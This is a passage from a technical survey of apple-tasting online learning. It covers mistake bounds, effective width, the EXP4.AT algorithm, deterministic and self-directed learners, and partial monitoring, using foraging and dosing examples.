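on some sequence. Their proof converts learners in the opposite direction, from apple tasting to full information. If an apple-tasting learner made fewer errors than this, it would yield a deterministic full-information learner that stayed below both limits, which the condition says is impossible.

In the upper bound, M₊ and M₋ are limits that one particular learner never exceeds, but in the lower bound they are thresholds, and every learner must reach at least one of them.

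When only one species is good, a full-information learner that never misses a good mushroom has to eat every new species until it finds the good one, and the adversary can delay that for as long as it likes. So every learner either misses at least one good mushroom or lets the adversary make it eat any number of bad ones. With M₋ = 1 and M₊ arbitrarily large, the lower bound is ¼√T, or 25 errors in 10,000 rounds. The block argument gives 50 for the same case, and the conversion guarantees at most 200.

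The minimum in the formula matters for the eight shade rules. Here M₋ is 1, and M₊ is 7 because an adversary can make a learner that never misses a good mushroom eat seven bad ones, by showing shades 1 to 7 in order when all of them are bad. The lower bound is therefore 3.5 for any horizon of 196 rounds or more, since the minimum is then M₊. For some classes, then, mistakes need not keep growing with T, because a learner can avoid missing any good items by accepting a fixed number of harmful trials.

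A learner has no such option when only one of endlessly many species is good. The conversion's limit on harmful trials is 100 for 10,000 rounds, 1,000 for a million and 10,000 for a hundred million. Their rate falls from one round in a hundred to one in ten thousand, but their total can grow without bound.

The harmful trials accumulate even though every label is correct and one rule in the class is exactly right, because each bad mushroom rules out only one species and there are always more that might be the good one. A forager that never eats avoids every bad mushroom but might miss a good one in every round. If it instead limits itself to a fixed number of bad mushrooms for life, the number of good ones it misses could still grow in proportion to T.

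## Which hypothesis classes are cheap, costly or impossible to learn

A learner can hold its errors to seven on the eight shade rules however long the game lasts, but with one good species among endlessly many, no learner can hold its expected errors below any fixed number. Raman and colleagues proved that in the realizable setting, the smallest expected number of errors a learner can guarantee stays below a constant, grows in proportion to √T or grows in proportion to T, where T is the horizon. They also worked out which classes have which rate. If T rises from 10,000 to a million, the number of errors levels off, rises about tenfold or rises about a hundredfold. No class has any other rate, such as the logarithm or cube root of T. With full information, the number either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to T.

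Chase and Mehalel call the three kinds of class easy, hard and unlearnable. The older bounds of Long and colleagues depend on M₊ and M₋, which describe what full-information learners can do, so to use them one must first find a good learner. Raman and colleagues devised a test that uses only the class itself. It assigns each class a number called the *effective width*.

### Cutting the tree short

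The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that a class shatters. In a complete tree, every path has the same length, whatever mix of good and bad labels it contains. Complete trees suit full information, where the adversary forces one error on each item and then has to move to another.

In apple tasting, the adversary can keep repeating a good item that the learner refuses. It can therefore cause many mistakes with only a few good items, so the tree should allow paths that contain only a few.

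An *apple tree* is a complete tree of depth *d* with each path from the top cut off as soon as it has *w* good labels, where *w* is the tree's *width*. A path that never reaches *w* good labels continues to depth *d*.

At width 1, a single good label ends the path, so all that remains is a line of bad labels with an exit at every item. This is the deepest such tree for the eight shade rules:

```
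shade 1 --bad-- shade 2 --bad-- shade 3 --bad-- ... shade 7 --bad-- rule 8
   |               |               |                   |
  good            good            good                good
   |               |               |                   |
 rule 1          rule 2          rule 3              rule 7
```

The shade rules shatter this tree, which has depth 7. They cannot shatter a deeper tree, because it would have at least nine ends, each end needs its own rule, and there are only eight rules.

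At width 2, a path continues after its first good label and stops at the second. The deepest such tree that the shade rules shatter has depth 3, since a tree of depth 4 would have 11 ends. Write D(*w*) for the greatest depth at width *w*. For the shade rules, D(1) is 7 and D(*w*) is 3 for every *w* ≥ 2. D(*w*) never rises as *w* increases, because trimming a wide tree gives a narrower one of the same depth. Once *w* exceeds the Littlestone dimension, D(*w*) equals that dimension.

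The effective width, W, is the smallest *w* for which D(*w*) is finite. For the shade rules, it is 1.

### Four classes

| Class | Littlestone dimension | D(1) | D(2) | Effective width | Errors grow like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight shade rules | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1 | a constant |
| Every species good but one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | a constant |
| One species good | 1 | infinite | 1 | 2 | √T |
| Cut-off anywhere between 0 and 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite | T |

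Any finite class has effective width 1 because a width-1 tree of depth *d* has *d* + 1 ends, so its depth can't exceed the number of rules in the class minus one.

When there are infinitely many species and exactly one is bad, a width-1 tree can't go past its first item, because once species A is bad, every other species must be good. If exactly one species is good instead, the adversary can label A bad, then B, then C, and so on indefinitely, since each new species might still be the good one. D(1) is therefore infinite. A width-2 tree of depth 2 would need both labels to be possible after the first good one, but finding the good species determines all the other labels. So D(2) is 1 and the effective width is 2.

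These two classes have the same Littlestone dimension because swapping "good" and "bad" turns one into the other, and a complete tree has the same shape after the swap. In the first class, a long run of good labels can end in one bad species that reveals the true rule, and the forager notices it because it is eating as it goes. In the second, a long run of bad labels can end in one good species that would reveal the rule, but the forager may refuse to eat it. Cutting paths at good labels removes the long run only in the first class.

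The effective width also measures how many such surprises are possible. Raman and colleagues show that the width is *k* + 1 if at most *k* species are good.

The last class, whose cut-off can be any real number, shatters complete trees of every depth, so its Littlestone dimension is infinite. Trimming these trees gives apple trees of any width and depth, so its effective width is infinite too. In general, the effective width is infinite exactly when the Littlestone dimension is. Any class that can be learned with full information can therefore also be learned under apple tasting, though learning can be much slower.

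The result for cut-offs depends on an adversary who keeps choosing items ever closer to the boundary. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) explains that when the items are instead drawn independently from a fixed distribution, learnability depends on the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way. For cut-offs it is 1, because no rule accepts the paler of two mushrooms and rejects the darker. Devale and colleagues showed that the VC dimension also replaces the Littlestone dimension as the test of learnability when the learner chooses the order of the items.

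### Upper and lower bounds

Raman and colleagues prove that the best learner's worst-case expected number of errors is at most

D(W) + 2√((W − 1)T)

and at least

⅛ · min{max{√((W − 1)T), L}, T},

where L is the Littlestone dimension. The bounds also explain why no class falls between the constant rate and √T. The effective width is a whole number. If it is 1, the term with T vanishes from the upper bound. If it is 2 or any larger finite number, √T appears in both bounds.

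The upper bound comes from a full-information learner that misses at most *w* − 1 good items and makes at most D(*w*) harmful trials. It starts with width *w* and keeps a version space, the set of rules consistent with the labels so far. When these rules disagree about an item, the learner acts if a "bad" label would reduce the greatest depth at its current width, and otherwise refuses. Each harmful trial lowers that depth by at least one, and each missed good item lowers the width by one. Once the width reaches 1, the learner misses no further good items. Applying the random-trial conversion to this learner, with M₋ = *w* − 1 and M₊ = D(*w*), gives the bound.

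The lower bound comes from applying the block argument to an apple tree. Suppose at most ten species are good and T is 10,000. The adversary can use a tree of width 10 and depth 316, showing each species 31 times. As before, the adversary makes a species bad if the learner would probably eat it, which adds at least half an expected error, and good if the learner would probably refuse it, which adds at least 15.5. The walk ends either after ten good species, with at least 155 expected errors, or after 316 species with fewer than ten good ones, with at least 158. The general formula gives a lower bound of only about 40, and the upper bound is 642.

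For classes of effective width 2 or more, the two bounds differ by a factor of at most 24 once T is large enough. At effective width 1 they can differ by much more, because the lower bound depends on L and the upper bound on D(1). Both kinds of rule over 20 yes-or-no features form finite classes, so both have effective width 1. D(1) is 20 if any one feature on the list makes a mushroom good, but 1,048,575 if the mushroom needs every feature on the list. The second value is so large because the adversary can show mushrooms with few features before those with many, all of them bad, and each one eliminates only a single list.

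A constant that large is useless over any realistic horizon, and a learner does better to act as if the class were infinite. Raman and colleagues' upper bound allows this, since it holds for any width *w* in place of W. Suppose the forager's scale has a million shades instead of seven. With a mycologist, it could keep its errors to 19. Without one, over 10,000 rounds, its guarantee depends on the width it picks:

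| Width *w* | Good items the inner learner may miss | D(*w*) | Bound on expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,413 | 1,613 |
| 3 | 2 | 181 | 464 |
| 4 | 3 | 70 | 416 |
| 5 | 4 | 42 | 442 |
| 20 | 19 | 19 | 891 |

The best choice is width 4. Width 1 gives a bound a hundred times larger than the number of rounds, and width 1 becomes the best choice only when T reaches about 250 billion.

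The large constant also reflects a real limit on deterministic learners. Chase and Mehalel show that when T is at least the square of D(1), an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make D(1) errors. The adversary shows each item on the width-1 tree D(1) times. If the learner would ever act on the item, the adversary makes it bad, and the learner makes at least one error. If the learner would refuse every time, the adversary makes it good, and the learner makes D(1) errors on that item alone.

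### Acting whenever some rule allows it

When D(1) is small, the best learner simply acts whenever at least one surviving rule classifies the item as good, as the forager and the orchard worker did with the shade rules. It doesn't need to randomize or know the number of rounds in advance.

This learner never misses a good item, so all its errors are harmful trials. Raman and colleagues show that it makes at most D(1) of them, because each one makes the deepest width-1 tree shorter. If a harmful trial left the depth unchanged at *d*, the surviving rules would shatter a width-1 tree of depth *d*, and all of them would call the item just tried bad. Some rule that the trial eliminated had called it good. Putting the item on top of the tree, with that rule at its exit, would give a tree of depth *d* + 1 for the version space before the trial, which contradicts its maximum depth of *d*.

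This is close to ideal in an orchard or on an inspection line, but for a forager every error means eating something poisonous. If each of the seven possible poisonings with the shade rules carried the risk of death that Brandecker and colleagues report for amatoxins, a forager who went through all seven would have a 52% to 79% chance of dying. If all species but one are good, the forager makes at most one error, but that error could be fatal if the bad species is the death cap.

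If there are 20 species and any combination of good and bad is possible, L and D(1) are both 20, so the worst-case total is 20 errors whether or not a mycologist provides full information. A forager with a mycologist can refuse each species the first time it appears and still learn its label, so its errors are at most 20 missed meals. But a forager without one can keep to 20 errors only by eating every species once, and in the worst case all 20 are poisonous. Effective width doesn't reflect this difference because it concerns the total number of errors and gives both kinds the same weight.

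### When several labels are acceptable

The same three growth rates appear in a seemingly unrelated problem. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) considers rules that may allow more than one label for an item. For instance, a program that compresses Python code may try to learn which characters can come next. After "2=" the next character must be another "=", but after "2==" Python's rules allow many characters.

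The learner predicts a set of labels and then sees one label that the true rule allows. The prediction is correct if the set includes that label and no label that the rule forbids. Leaving out the label that appeared is an *overconfidence* mistake, which the learner sees at once. Including a forbidden label is an *underconfidence* mistake, which the learner can't detect, because a label that doesn't appear may be forbidden or may be allowed but not shown this time.

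An underconfidence mistake thus resembles a missed good item, and Kosoy turns the resemblance into an exact translation. For a good item, the translated rule allows only the label "good". For a bad item, it allows both labels. Acting becomes the prediction "good", and refusing becomes the prediction "good or bad":

| Item | Labels allowed | Learner acts: predicts "good" | Learner refuses: predicts "good or bad" |
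|---|---|---|---|
| Good | good | correct | underconfidence mistake, unnoticed |
| Bad | good or bad | overconfidence mistake if "bad" appears | correct |

The games still differ in two ways. First, the learner in the ambiguous game sees a label even when it refuses, but the adversary can always make that label "good", which is compatible with every rule and so gives the learner no information. Second, the adversary may show "good" when the learner acts on a bad item, but that round then does not count as a mistake. This option can only help the adversary, so any learner for the ambiguous game can be turned into an apple-tasting learner that makes no more mistakes.

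For the other direction, Kosoy shows that the adversary's trees for the ambiguous game also work for apple tasting, because there is no equally simple way to convert a learner. The adversary follows the "bad" branch when the learner acts and the "good" branch when it refuses. Together, the two arguments prove that the best deterministic learner has exactly the same mistake bound in both games, for every class and every horizon. The class with one good species becomes a class in which one item allows only "good" and every other item allows both labels. The learner's mistakes still grow like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

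Because the bounds are equal, lower bounds for apple tasting carry over to the ambiguous game. Kosoy uses one from Long and colleagues: for any number *k* of rules, at least two, there is a class of that size that forces every deterministic apple-tasting learner to make at least

min{T/2, (*k* − 1)/(2√2), ⅛√(T ln *k* / ln(1 + T/ln *k*))}

errors. For a thousand rules and a million rounds, this is about 95 errors, whereas a majority vote with full information makes at most nine. Kosoy's own upper bound for *k* rules and *l* possible labels is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of T, *k* and *l*√(T log *k*). The lower bound from apple tasting shows that nobody can improve this by more than a factor of about *l*√(log T). Kosoy also constructed a separate class for games with many labels, which shows that the factor *l* could at best shrink to √*l*.

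## Noisy labels, deterministic learners and a free choice of order

The three growth rates hold when one rule in the class labels every item correctly, the learner may act at random, and an adversary decides which item comes next. Dropping either of the first two assumptions makes the problem harder. Letting the learner choose the order can make it much easier, and some classes that were impossible to learn can then be learned with a single error.

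### Weights instead of deletions

A wrong label can make a learner delete its best rule, as when a forager eats a safe mushroom and falls ill from something else. With full information, later labels would reveal the mistake. Under apple tasting, the forager then refuses more mushrooms, so it sees fewer labels that could reveal the mistake.

Long and colleagues left noisy labels as an open problem in 2000. Raman and colleagues solved it with an algorithm called EXP4.AT, which they adapted from one that Alon and colleagues had designed for bandit-like problems. It consults N *experts*, each of which recommends acting or refusing in every round. A hypothesis can serve as an expert, and so can another learning algorithm. The experts start with equal weights that sum to 1, and each round has four steps:

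1. The learner adds up the weights of the experts that recommend acting. Call the sum A.
2. It acts with probability *p* = (1 − η)A + η, where η is a small fixed number.
3. If it acted, it charges 1/*p* points to every expert whose recommendation was wrong. If it refused, it charges nobody.
4. It multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × charge), then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1 again.

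The number η sets how fast the weights change. The learner also acts with probability at least η, so it never stops collecting labels.

Dividing by *p* makes up for the rounds without a label. If the learner acts with probability 1/50, it sees an expert's error only one time in 50, but then penalizes that expert 50 points. The average penalty is one point per error, as it would be with full information.

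Suppose there are 1,000 experts and 100,000 rounds. Raman and colleagues set η to √(ln N / 2T), which is about 0.0059 here. If only one expert recommends eating the first mushroom, the forager eats it with probability 0.69%. If the forager eats it and it is good, the other 999 experts are each given a loss of about 146 points. This cuts their weights to 43% of their previous values and raises the lone dissenter's share from 0.1% to 0.23%. If the mushroom is bad, the dissenter's weight falls to 43% of its previous value, but the dissenter isn't eliminated and can recover.

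### What the floor costs

The expected regret of EXP4.AT is at most 3√(T ln N), or about 2,500 in this example. With full information, the method that picks a rule with probability proportional to its weight has a bound of about 590 for the same numbers, so seeing labels only after risky actions raises the bound roughly fourfold.

The proof first bounds the regret by ln N/η + 2ηT. The first term is the regret from starting without knowing which expert is best, and it shrinks as η grows and the weights change faster. The second covers the forced trials and the random errors in the loss estimates. At the chosen η the two terms are equal, about 1,175 each.

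Even a charge of 146 points for one error changes the weights little when *p* is small, because only differences between experts matter. Nearly all the weight then belongs to experts that recommended refusing. If the item turns out to be good, they all receive the same charge, and the rescaling in step 4 cancels most of the effect.

The floor makes the learner act about 590 times in 100,000 rounds even if all thousand experts always recommend refusing. If every mushroom is bad, the experts are right and each of these actions is a poisoning.

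As with the random-trial conversion, the learner can skip these trials by following the experts whenever they all agree. On those trials it errs only when every expert errs, so its regret doesn't rise, and the label it misses would have added the same loss to every expert. The learner can no longer skip any trials if even one expert always recommends eating, because the experts then disagree whenever the others refuse.

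### From experts to hypothesis classes

An infinite class has too many rules to give each one a weight, so Raman and colleagues instead weight a finite set of experts, using a construction that Ben-David and colleagues devised for full information. Each expert runs the standard optimal algorithm but reverses its prediction in at most L rounds chosen beforehand, where L is the Littlestone dimension. If the labels came from some rule *h*, the standard optimal algorithm would make at most L errors, so the expert that reverses exactly those predictions agrees with *h* in every round. About T^L experts are enough to imitate every rule in the class over T rounds.

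With T^L experts, EXP4.AT has an expected regret of at most 3√(L·T ln T). The lower bound is √(L·T/8), which holds even with full information. For a class of dimension 1 and 100,000 rounds, the best possible regret is therefore between 112 and about 3,200. Most of that gap comes from constants, but a factor of √(ln T), about 3.4 here, grows with the horizon. Raman and colleagues note that Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues removed this factor for full information in 2021, but they leave open whether it can also be removed under apple tasting.

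The Littlestone dimension therefore determines the regret under noise, up to that factor, and effective width no longer matters. With arbitrary labels, regret grows like √T even for a class that can be learned with a constant number of errors when labels are perfect.

### Counting missed chances

EXP4.AT and the random-trial conversion are randomized, so their guarantees hold only on average. Chase and Mehalel give several reasons to want a deterministic learner. Its bound holds in every run, and it needs no source of random numbers, so an adversary can't exploit one by discovering how it works.

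A learner does not need randomness for the class with one good species. Over 10,000 rounds, the forager refuses each species the first 100 times it appears and eats it the next time. It therefore refuses the good species at most 100 times. Each bad species it eats has taken up 101 rounds, so it eats at most 99 of them and makes at most 199 errors in total. The random conversion has about the same bound, but only on average.

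This works because each trial tests one rule. But if half of the surviving rules recommend a mushroom, waiting 100 times is wasteful, since one bad result would delete half of them. Chase and Mehalel found a strategy that handles both extremes and the cases between them. For each surviving rule, the learner counts *missed chances*, the rounds in which the rule recommended acting and the learner refused. A rule with *d* missed chances has weight 2^(η*d*), where η is again a small number. The learner acts when the rules that recommend acting have a combined weight of at least *n*, the number of rules at the start. If the item is bad, the learner deletes all of those rules.

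With a million rules and 100,000 rounds, η is about 0.014, and a rule's weight doubles every 71 missed chances. If the same group of rules recommends an item each time it appears, the learner waits this long:

| Rules recommending the item | Refusals before the learner acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,412 |
| 10,000 | 471 |
| 500,000 | 71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 |

The first row also limits how many good items the learner misses. Each time it misses one, the true rule's count of missed chances rises by one. After 1,412 missed chances, that rule's weight alone reaches a million, and the learner follows the rule from then on.

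The total weight of all the rules, which starts at *n*, limits the number of harmful trials. In a round where the learner refuses, the rules recommending the item have a combined weight below *n*. The extra missed chance multiplies their weight by at most 1 + η, so the total grows by less than η*n*. Each harmful trial removes at least *n*. Because the total can't fall below zero, there can be at most ηT + 1 harmful trials over T rounds, which is again 1,412 here. Chase and Mehalel's own proof has a larger constant but the same growth. The learner makes at most 2,824 errors in all.

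In general, this learner's errors grow no faster than √(T log *n*). Using the same T^L experts as before, Chase and Mehalel extend the bound to every class of finite Littlestone dimension, where it grows as √(L·T log T). So every class that is learnable with full information is also learnable by a deterministic learner under apple tasting, as Raman and colleagues had conjectured.

### The price of being predictable

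When one rule is exactly right, randomized learners make at most about √(L·T) errors, so giving up randomness multiplies this bound by at most √(log T). Chase and Mehalel prove that for some classes no deterministic learner can avoid this factor. Each rule in these classes accepts few enough items that a harmful trial eliminates only a small share of the rules, but enough that a learner that refuses every item makes many errors. Their existence proof draws the rules at random, and nobody has yet described such a class explicitly. The extra factor isn't needed for the class with one good species.

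Noise makes the difference between random and deterministic learners much larger. Let *k* be the number of errors the best rule makes. For any class of finite effective width above 1, a random learner's errors grow like *k* + √T, up to logarithmic factors, while a deterministic learner's grow like √(T*k*) + √T. If *k* is about √T, the random learner's errors grow like √T and the deterministic learner's like T^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the random learner makes 1,000 errors in a million rounds and the deterministic learner makes about 32,000.

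For example, with T = 10,000, *k* = 100 and again at most one good species, the adversary causes this by showing ten species for 1,000 rounds each and labelling a species "bad" whenever the forager eats it.

- If the forager eats some species fewer than 100 times, the adversary makes that species good and labels it "good" in every round where the forager refused it. The rule for that species is wrong in fewer than 100 rounds, and the forager is wrong in all 1,000.
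- If the forager eats every species at least 100 times, the adversary makes them all bad, and the forager has made at least 1,000 harmful trials.

The first case depends on the adversary knowing when the forager will eat, so that it can put the false labels in exactly those rounds. It can't do this if the forager eats at random. With at most 100 false labels in 1,000 rounds, a random trial would usually reveal the true label. Ordinary noise doesn't depend on when the learner eats either, so T^(3/4) is more relevant to a hostile source of labels than to a forager in a wood.

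Chase and Mehalel's learner for noisy labels keeps the counters of missed chances but deletes a rule only after that rule has recommended *k* + 1 harmful trials. It doesn't need to know *k* or T beforehand, because it can start with low guesses and, whenever one proves too small, double it and restart the count.

For classes of effective width 1, allowances alone are enough. If the best of the eight shade rules errs at most ten times, the forager can eat whenever a rule with allowance left recommends it. Rule 8 never recommends eating, and each of the other seven can recommend at most 11 bad mushrooms before the forager deletes it, so the forager eats at most 77 bad mushrooms. The forager misses a good mushroom only when the best rule is also wrong, which adds at most ten errors. The total is therefore at most 87 errors, however long the game lasts. Chase and Mehalel's lower bound for any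 deterministic learner is 77 errors once there are at least 539 rounds.

On the same problem, EXP4.AT has a weaker guarantee of at most about 440 expected errors over 10,000 rounds. With more noise, EXP4.AT has the better guarantee. If the best rule errs 1,000 times in 100,000 rounds, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least 7,007 errors, while EXP4.AT makes at most about 2,400 in expectation.

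### Choosing which item comes next

An adversary that picks the order can save the revealing items for last or repeat the unhelpful ones. In *self-directed learning*, the learner can see all the items and chooses which to deal with next. In *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning*, Devulapalli and Hanneke (2024) compare this to solving a jigsaw puzzle made by a friend, who corrects each misplaced piece. The solver can choose any unused piece, so they can start with the easy ones.

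Earlier work on the free choice of order studied full information. Devale and colleagues combined that choice with apple tasting. The adversary gives the learner *n* items, possibly with repeats. The learner picks one, acts or refuses, sees the label only if it acted, and repeats this until no items remain. The adversary may still choose the labels during the game, as long as some rule in the class fits them.

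Three quantities decide how fast the errors grow:

- The VC dimension, which is 1 for cut-offs, again decides whether the class is learnable at all.
- The *star number* is the size of the largest set of items for which one rule calls them all bad and, for each item, another rule calls only that item good. (Its full name is the ∅-centered star number.)
- The *self-directed dimension* is the number of errors an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner that chooses the order and has full information.

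There are four possible rates, one more than when the adversary chooses the order:

| VC dimension | Star number | Self-directed dimension | Errors on *n* items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | infinite | infinite | proportional to *n* | any labelling of endlessly many species |
| finite | infinite | finite or infinite | about √*n* | one species good |
| finite | finite | infinite | grows, at most like log *n* | a specially built class |
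| finite | finite | finite | a constant | cut-offs on a scale |

The second rate holds up to a logarithmic factor. For the specially built class, the errors grow at least as fast as log log *n*. Devale and colleagues had expected only three rates and tried for a long time to prove a constant bound whenever the star number is finite. They built the counterexample from a 1999 construction by Kuhlmann, which they found through GPT-5.6 Pro.

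An infinite star number leads to many mistakes because it lets the adversary hide one good item among many bad ones, and choosing the order doesn't help to find it. Suppose the forager has 100 baskets of 100 mushrooms, each holding a single species. With probability about 66%, the adversary makes one randomly chosen basket good, and otherwise all are bad. If the forager tries nothing, it misses about 66 good mushrooms on average. If it tries one mushroom from each basket until it finds a good one, it eats about 66 bad ones on average. Devale and colleagues chose the probabilities so that stopping partway is no better.

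When the star number and the self-directed dimension are both finite, their product bounds the number of errors. The learner simulates how a full-information learner would go through the items if all its predictions were right. It then uses real trials to find the first wrong prediction, which takes at most as many harmful trials as the star number, updates its list of rules and starts again. A good full-information learner makes at most as many errors as the self-directed dimension, which limits the number of searches.

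If only the VC dimension is finite, the learner can ignore any rule that accepts very few of the remaining items, because if that rule is true, refusing everything left will miss only those few. Some item must be accepted by a substantial share of the other rules, and the learner tries the item that most of these rules accept. Each harmful trial then eliminates a substantial share of them.

### Raising the dose

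A free choice of order helps most when the learner has to find a cut-off on a scale. Suppose a clinic has a set of possible doses of a drug, and every dose below some unknown cut-off is safe while every dose above it is toxic. Acting means giving a dose, and a good item is a safe dose. The clinic gives the doses in increasing order until one proves toxic, then refuses all the higher ones.

The clinic makes at most one harmful trial and never refuses a safe dose, however many doses there are. The star number is 1 because, of two doses, the higher can't be the only safe one. Devulapalli and Hanneke show that the self-directed dimension is also 1 for classes of VC dimension 1, which include cut-offs. The product bound is therefore one error, which matches the clinic's result.

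If an adversary picks the doses, it can keep choosing midpoints, as it did with the shades of mushroom caps, so that the errors grow in proportion to the number of rounds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the cut-off class to illustrate that finite Littlestone dimension is a strong assumption.

The adversary needs a continuous scale for this. After 50 halvings, the doses differ by less than one part in a quadrillion, which is too little to measure. A fixed list of doses limits the errors in any order, but the order still matters. *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) reports that, with full information, the learner makes one error if it orders the *n* items itself and about log *n* in the worst order. For the eight shade rules under apple tasting, a forager that starts with the darkest cap and works towards paler ones would be poisoned at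 most once instead of up to seven times.

### What dose escalation takes for granted

The clinic needs every dose to be available whenever it wants to try it. A forager usually has to decide about whatever mushroom it finds next, and can't choose a darker one if the first is pale. A doctor whose patient will respond only to a high dose has the same problem.

The clinic also needs to know whether the safe doses lie below or above the cut-off, because if it assumes the wrong direction, it starts with the most dangerous dose. Not knowing the direction hardly changes the number of errors. The clinic can try the lowest dose and, if that is toxic, start again from the highest and work down, making at most two harmful trials. But one of those two may be the highest dose on the list, and it still counts as only one error.

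The number of errors also rises when the learner knows less than this. Suppose the safe doses form a window that could be anywhere on the scale, and doses below or above it are harmful. The window may contain only one of the available doses, so the star number is infinite and the problem is as hard as finding one good species. For 100 doses with 100 patients each, the adversary can force at least 66 expected errors, and the general upper bound is about 860.

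Stopping at the first bad result requires reliable labels. If the patient on the lowest dose has an unrelated heart attack, the clinic wrongly refuses every higher dose and gets no further evidence that could correct the mistake. For noisy labels, Devale and colleagues run EXP4.AT with one expert for each way the class can label the items, taking the items in any order. Its regret grows like the square root of the product of *n* and the VC dimension, up to a logarithmic factor. This limits the number of errors, but the algorithm gives every dose with probability at least η, and may give the highest dose before trying any lower one.

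## Apple tasting among games with partial feedback

In many problems besides apple tasting, the feedback a learner gets depends on its actions. A shop that sets a price learns only whether the customer bought at that price, and a spam filter may have to bother its user to get a label. *Partial monitoring* is the general theory of such problems. It describes each problem with two tables, which together determine how fast the best learner's regret grows.

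### Losses and signals

One table lists the learner's loss for each action and outcome, and the other lists the signal that the learner sees. These are the tables for apple tasting:

| Loss | Good item | Bad item |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 1 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 |

| Signal | Good item | Bad item |
|---|---|---|
| Act | "good" | "bad" |
| Refuse | nothing | nothing |

The learner knows both tables from the start, but in each round it sees only the signal. The forager can look up its loss after eating a mushroom, because the signal then reveals the outcome, but not after refusing one.

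In the basic version the items have no descriptions, so every mushroom looks the same. Regret is then the forager's total loss minus that of the better of two fixed policies, always eating and always refusing.

### Four rates and nothing between them

Antos and colleagues showed that almost every game with two outcomes has one of four rates of regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, completed the classification for all games with finitely many actions and outcomes:

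| Class | Regret over T rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | apple tasting if bad mushrooms did no harm |
| Easy | about √T | apple tasting |
| Hard | about T^(2/3) | guessing labels that cost a full point to see |
| Hopeless | proportional to T | apple tasting if eating revealed nothing either |

Ignoring constants, the last three rates come to 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000 over a million rounds. The 2018 bound for easy games still had a logarithmic factor, which *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) removed.

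A game is trivial if one action is at least as good as every other whatever the outcome. Otherwise, its class depends on how the learner can compare actions. The learner needs to know only the difference in loss between *neighbours*, not the loss of each action. Two actions are neighbours if a small change in the mix of outcomes can move the best choice directly from one to the other.

A game is *globally observable* if the learner can work out the loss difference between any two neighbours by combining signals from all its actions. It is *locally observable* if the learner can do this using only signals from the two neighbours and from any action that ties with both at the point where the best choice changes. Locally observable games are easy, games that are only globally observable are hard, and the rest are hopeless. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023)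 uses the theorem to get regret rates for ranking problems by checking observability alone.

Apple tasting is locally observable because the learner can estimate the difference in loss between the two neighbouring actions, refusing and acting, using only the signals from acting. The loss from refusing minus the loss from acting is +1 for a good item and −1 for a bad one. The learner can therefore count each "good" signal as +1, each "bad" signal as −1 and silence as 0. Dividing these numbers by the probability of acting, as in EXP4.AT, makes the estimate correct on average.

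### When a label costs a fee

Suppose a spam filter never hears about its mistakes unless it asks the user, and asking costs a fee *c*. This is the *label-efficient* game:

| | Genuine message | Spam | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | *c* | *c* | the label |
| Deliver to inbox | 0 | 1 | nothing |
| Send to spam folder | 1 | 0 | nothing |

With a fee of 1, asking is never the best action, because guessing at random loses only ½ on average. The two guesses are therefore neighbours, and neither gives any feedback. The filter can compare them only by asking, so the game is globally but not locally observable, which makes it hard.

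Lattimore and Szepesvári show that the game becomes easy if the fee is above zero and at most ½. With a fee of 0.2, for example, the filter should send everything to the spam folder if fewer than 20% of messages are genuine, deliver everything if more than 80% are, and always ask in between. Asking lies between the two guesses, so each pair of neighbouring actions includes the one that reveals the label.

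For games with two outcomes, Antos and colleagues turned this into a simple test. They list the actions that can be best, in the order they become best as the share of good items rises. If two silent actions are adjacent, the game is hard (provided some action reveals the label), and otherwise it is easy. Their learner for easy games splits the list into pairs, each of which is either a full-information game or a version of apple tasting. Their theorem left out borderline cases, such as a fee of exactly ½, where asking can at most tie for best. The 2018 proof covers these too.

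### Why the rates differ

Suppose good and bad items arrive at random, and one of two actions loses *g* less per round on average than the other. In apple tasting, the share of good items is either ½ + *g*/2 or ½ − *g*/2. The learner needs about 1/*g*² labels to tell which, because the share estimated from *n* labels is typically off by about 1/(2√*n*).

In apple tasting, a label costs nothing extra if acting is the better action, and costs *g* on average if refusing is better. All the labels together therefore cost at most about *g* × 1/*g*² = 1/*g*. In the label-efficient game with a fee of 1, each label costs about half a point more than a guess, however small *g* is. The total is then about 1/*g*², ignoring constants. In either game, the learner can also forgo labels and stick to one action, which costs at most *g*T. Over a million rounds, the cheaper option costs roughly this much:

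| Gap *g* | Labels needed | Apple tasting | Label-efficient game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000,000 | 100 | 100 |

The worst gap for apple tasting satisfies 1/*g* = *g*T, so *g* = 1/√T and the regret is √T. For the label-efficient game, the worst gap satisfies 1/*g*² = *g*T, so *g* = T^(−1/3) and the regret is T^(2/3). Apple tasting has lower regret because its informative action may also be the best action. When the gap is small, the learner needs many labels, but each one adds little regret.

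This argument assumes random items, but √T is also achievable against an adversary that fixes the sequence beforehand. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple method. The forager normally refuses, but in each round it starts a run of eating with probability κ. It continues the run while the good mushrooms in it outnumber the bad ones. If the first mushroom is bad, the run ends immediately, and the forager has made one more error than it would have by refusing. If the first is good, the run ends once it contains equal numbers of good and bad mushrooms, so the forager has made as many errors as it would have by refusing.

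With 10,000 rounds and κ = 1%, the forager on average starts at most 100 runs and so makes at most 100 more errors than if it had always refused. If always eating would have been better, a run started at some round would never have ended, but the forager may be slow to start it. The delay adds at most 1/κ = 100 expected errors, so the expected regret is at most 200.

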